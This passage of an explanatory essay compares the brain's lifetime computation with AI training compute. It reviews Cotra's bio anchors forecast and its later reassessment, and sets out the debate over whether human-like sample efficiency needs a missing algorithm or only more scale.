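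Counting each synapse as a parameter adds more guesswork. A synapse may hold only a few bits, but a neuron's branches may perform computations that would take many parameters to reproduce. The visual cortex needs a separate edge detector for each patch of the image, whereas many artificial networks reuse one detector across the whole image. Gwern mentions children who have half of their brain surgically removed and still develop surprisingly well, which suggests that many synapses are spare.

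### A lifetime of computation

Cotra assumes a person needs 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Carlsmith's full range gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training a model takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token: 2 for the forward pass and 4 to work out how to change the parameters. The last row below is a guess at a large closed model with 150 to 550 billion active parameters and 100 trillion tokens:

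| Model | Training FLOP | Lifetimes, brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s | At 10¹⁵ | At 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 330 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 36 | 0.4 |
| Large closed model | 0.9–3.3 × 10²⁶ | 9,000–33,000 | 90–330 | 0.9–3.3 |

On the middle estimate for the brain, the larger Llama's training used 36 lifetimes of brain computation but 75,000 times as many words as a young adult has encountered. The two ratios differ because the brain would perform about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for every word a person encounters by 18, roughly a thousand times what Llama's training used per token. Most of the brain's computation goes to seeing, moving and everything else a child does. The closed model's total is probably too low because it leaves out the repeated attempts at problems after pre-training.

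Adding earlier learning to a game's total makes the computation during the game negligible. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain's computation during a 7.4-minute puzzle is about one two-millionth of Cotra's lifetime estimate. A model that spends 30 million tokens on the same puzzle, at 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP each, adds less than a ten-millionth to a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. One could count only a share of the earlier total toward each game, but any share would be arbitrary, because people and models use their earlier learning for many other things, and developers can run millions of copies of a model after training it once.

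### Cotra's forecast

Cotra used such totals to estimate when AI developers could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She considered six ways of estimating the computation required. The weights below are hers, and the typical totals come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI:

| Estimate based on | Typical FLOP | Weight |
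|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback over months or years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The feedback time is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. Cotra's text gives 20% to the shortest feedback time and 15% to the longest, but Epoch AI's summary swaps the two figures.

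Cotra gave the lifetime estimate little weight for two main reasons. Models already needed far more examples than people did. And if 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, a company could have trained a transformative model for about $10 million, since AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. Even when she assumed a lifetime was the right starting point, she multiplied the estimate by about 1,000.

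In one of her smaller calculations, she estimated that a typical network able to learn new video games as well as a person would cost at least $200 million to train in 2020, or roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the prices she used. Training the models that learn ARC-AGI-3's games in fewer moves than people do probably took about 10²⁶ FLOP. That is fairly close to her estimate, given how rough it was, though these models trained mostly on text rather than games.

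Cotra's full model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Scott Alexander, a blogger who had reviewed the forecast earlier, concluded in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the date no longer looked plausible. He relied on a 2025 review by John Crox that compared the forecast's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices, but she had assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%.

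Over six years, efficiency grows about 5-fold at 30% a year and 729-fold at 200% a year. Cotra based her figure mainly on one study of image classifiers, which measured how much the computation needed to match a 2012 program had fallen. She said at the time that she had studied this part least. Later research found faster progress on harder tasks, where researchers had not yet used up the easy improvements.

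The choice of biological comparison mattered much less. Alexander reports that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the estimate for a brain-sized network with feedback over hours or days, because the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out. This supports the forecast but not the method, since there is no reason to expect totals for worms and for one childhood to err by the same amount in opposite directions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had objected to the whole approach because he expected some new kind of AI to make the calculations irrelevant. Alexander thinks that hasn't happened, although others see models that reason at length before they answer as such a change.

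If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, then in about four or five years a model as good as today's best could train with as much computation as a brain performs in one lifetime, by the middle estimate. It might still need far more text than a person does. Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning from each token, and attributes most of the recent progress to more and better data.

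### A missing algorithm, or size and computation

Patel and Byrnes think people learn in a way that AI researchers have yet to discover. Their favourite example is driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, or around 90,000 waking hours counting everything since birth. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its driver-assistance software. At 30 miles an hour, those distances take about 70 and 3,700 times as many hours as the teenager has been awake.

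Byrnes's version, which doesn't depend on those ratios, is that no known general learning program would learn to drive from 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books followed by 30 hours in a car. He says that if one could, someone would have used it, because this would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla do.

Knoche accepts that some pieces are missing but expects them to look familiar. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a person. He thinks the car's computer is part of the problem. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at half a byte each, while the brain has thousands of times as many synapses. A smaller network needs more data to perform as well. This explains why car makers need so many miles of driving data, but it doesn't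 answer Byrnes's point that nobody has trained a large network to drive the way a teenager learns, even in a data centre.

Both sides expect future systems to plan with a model of the world and to keep learning after training. They disagree about whether this will take more or less computation than today's methods. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough even to train a human-level AI from scratch, while Knoche thinks training would take at least a thousand times as much computation as the best such card can provide. A card that performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s would need about 380 years to do 10²⁴ FLOP. If the brain's useful work is 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s, as Byrnes believes, a lifetime of it comes to 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, which would take the card two weeks to five months.

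Most of the methods that already save data support Knoche, because they use more computation to do it. EfficientZero V2 examines dozens of imagined states before each real move. Yang and colleagues (2025) taught a language model to write new documents related to the ones in its training set, then trained on both. They got up to 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text, but needed a lot of extra computation. The grid patterns that Lee and colleagues used are an exception, since they saved both text and computation.

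The search for a better learning rule has also gone badly so far. Gwern reports that the many proposed rules that a brain could plausibly follow have at best roughly matched the standard method for training networks. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop that method, has suggested that GPT-4 may have a better learning algorithm than people do. But a missing algorithm could be something other than a learning rule, such as a way of choosing what to pay attention to or of turning one experience into lasting knowledge. The language models that practised Earthborne Rangers were weak at the latter until the autumn of 2026.

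A direct test would be to train very large models on 100 million well-chosen words, with as much computation as they can use, and then teach them a new board game. If they learned it as a schoolchild does, size and computation would explain most of the gap. If they still produced little more than plausible sentences, Patel and Byrnes would have a much stronger case.
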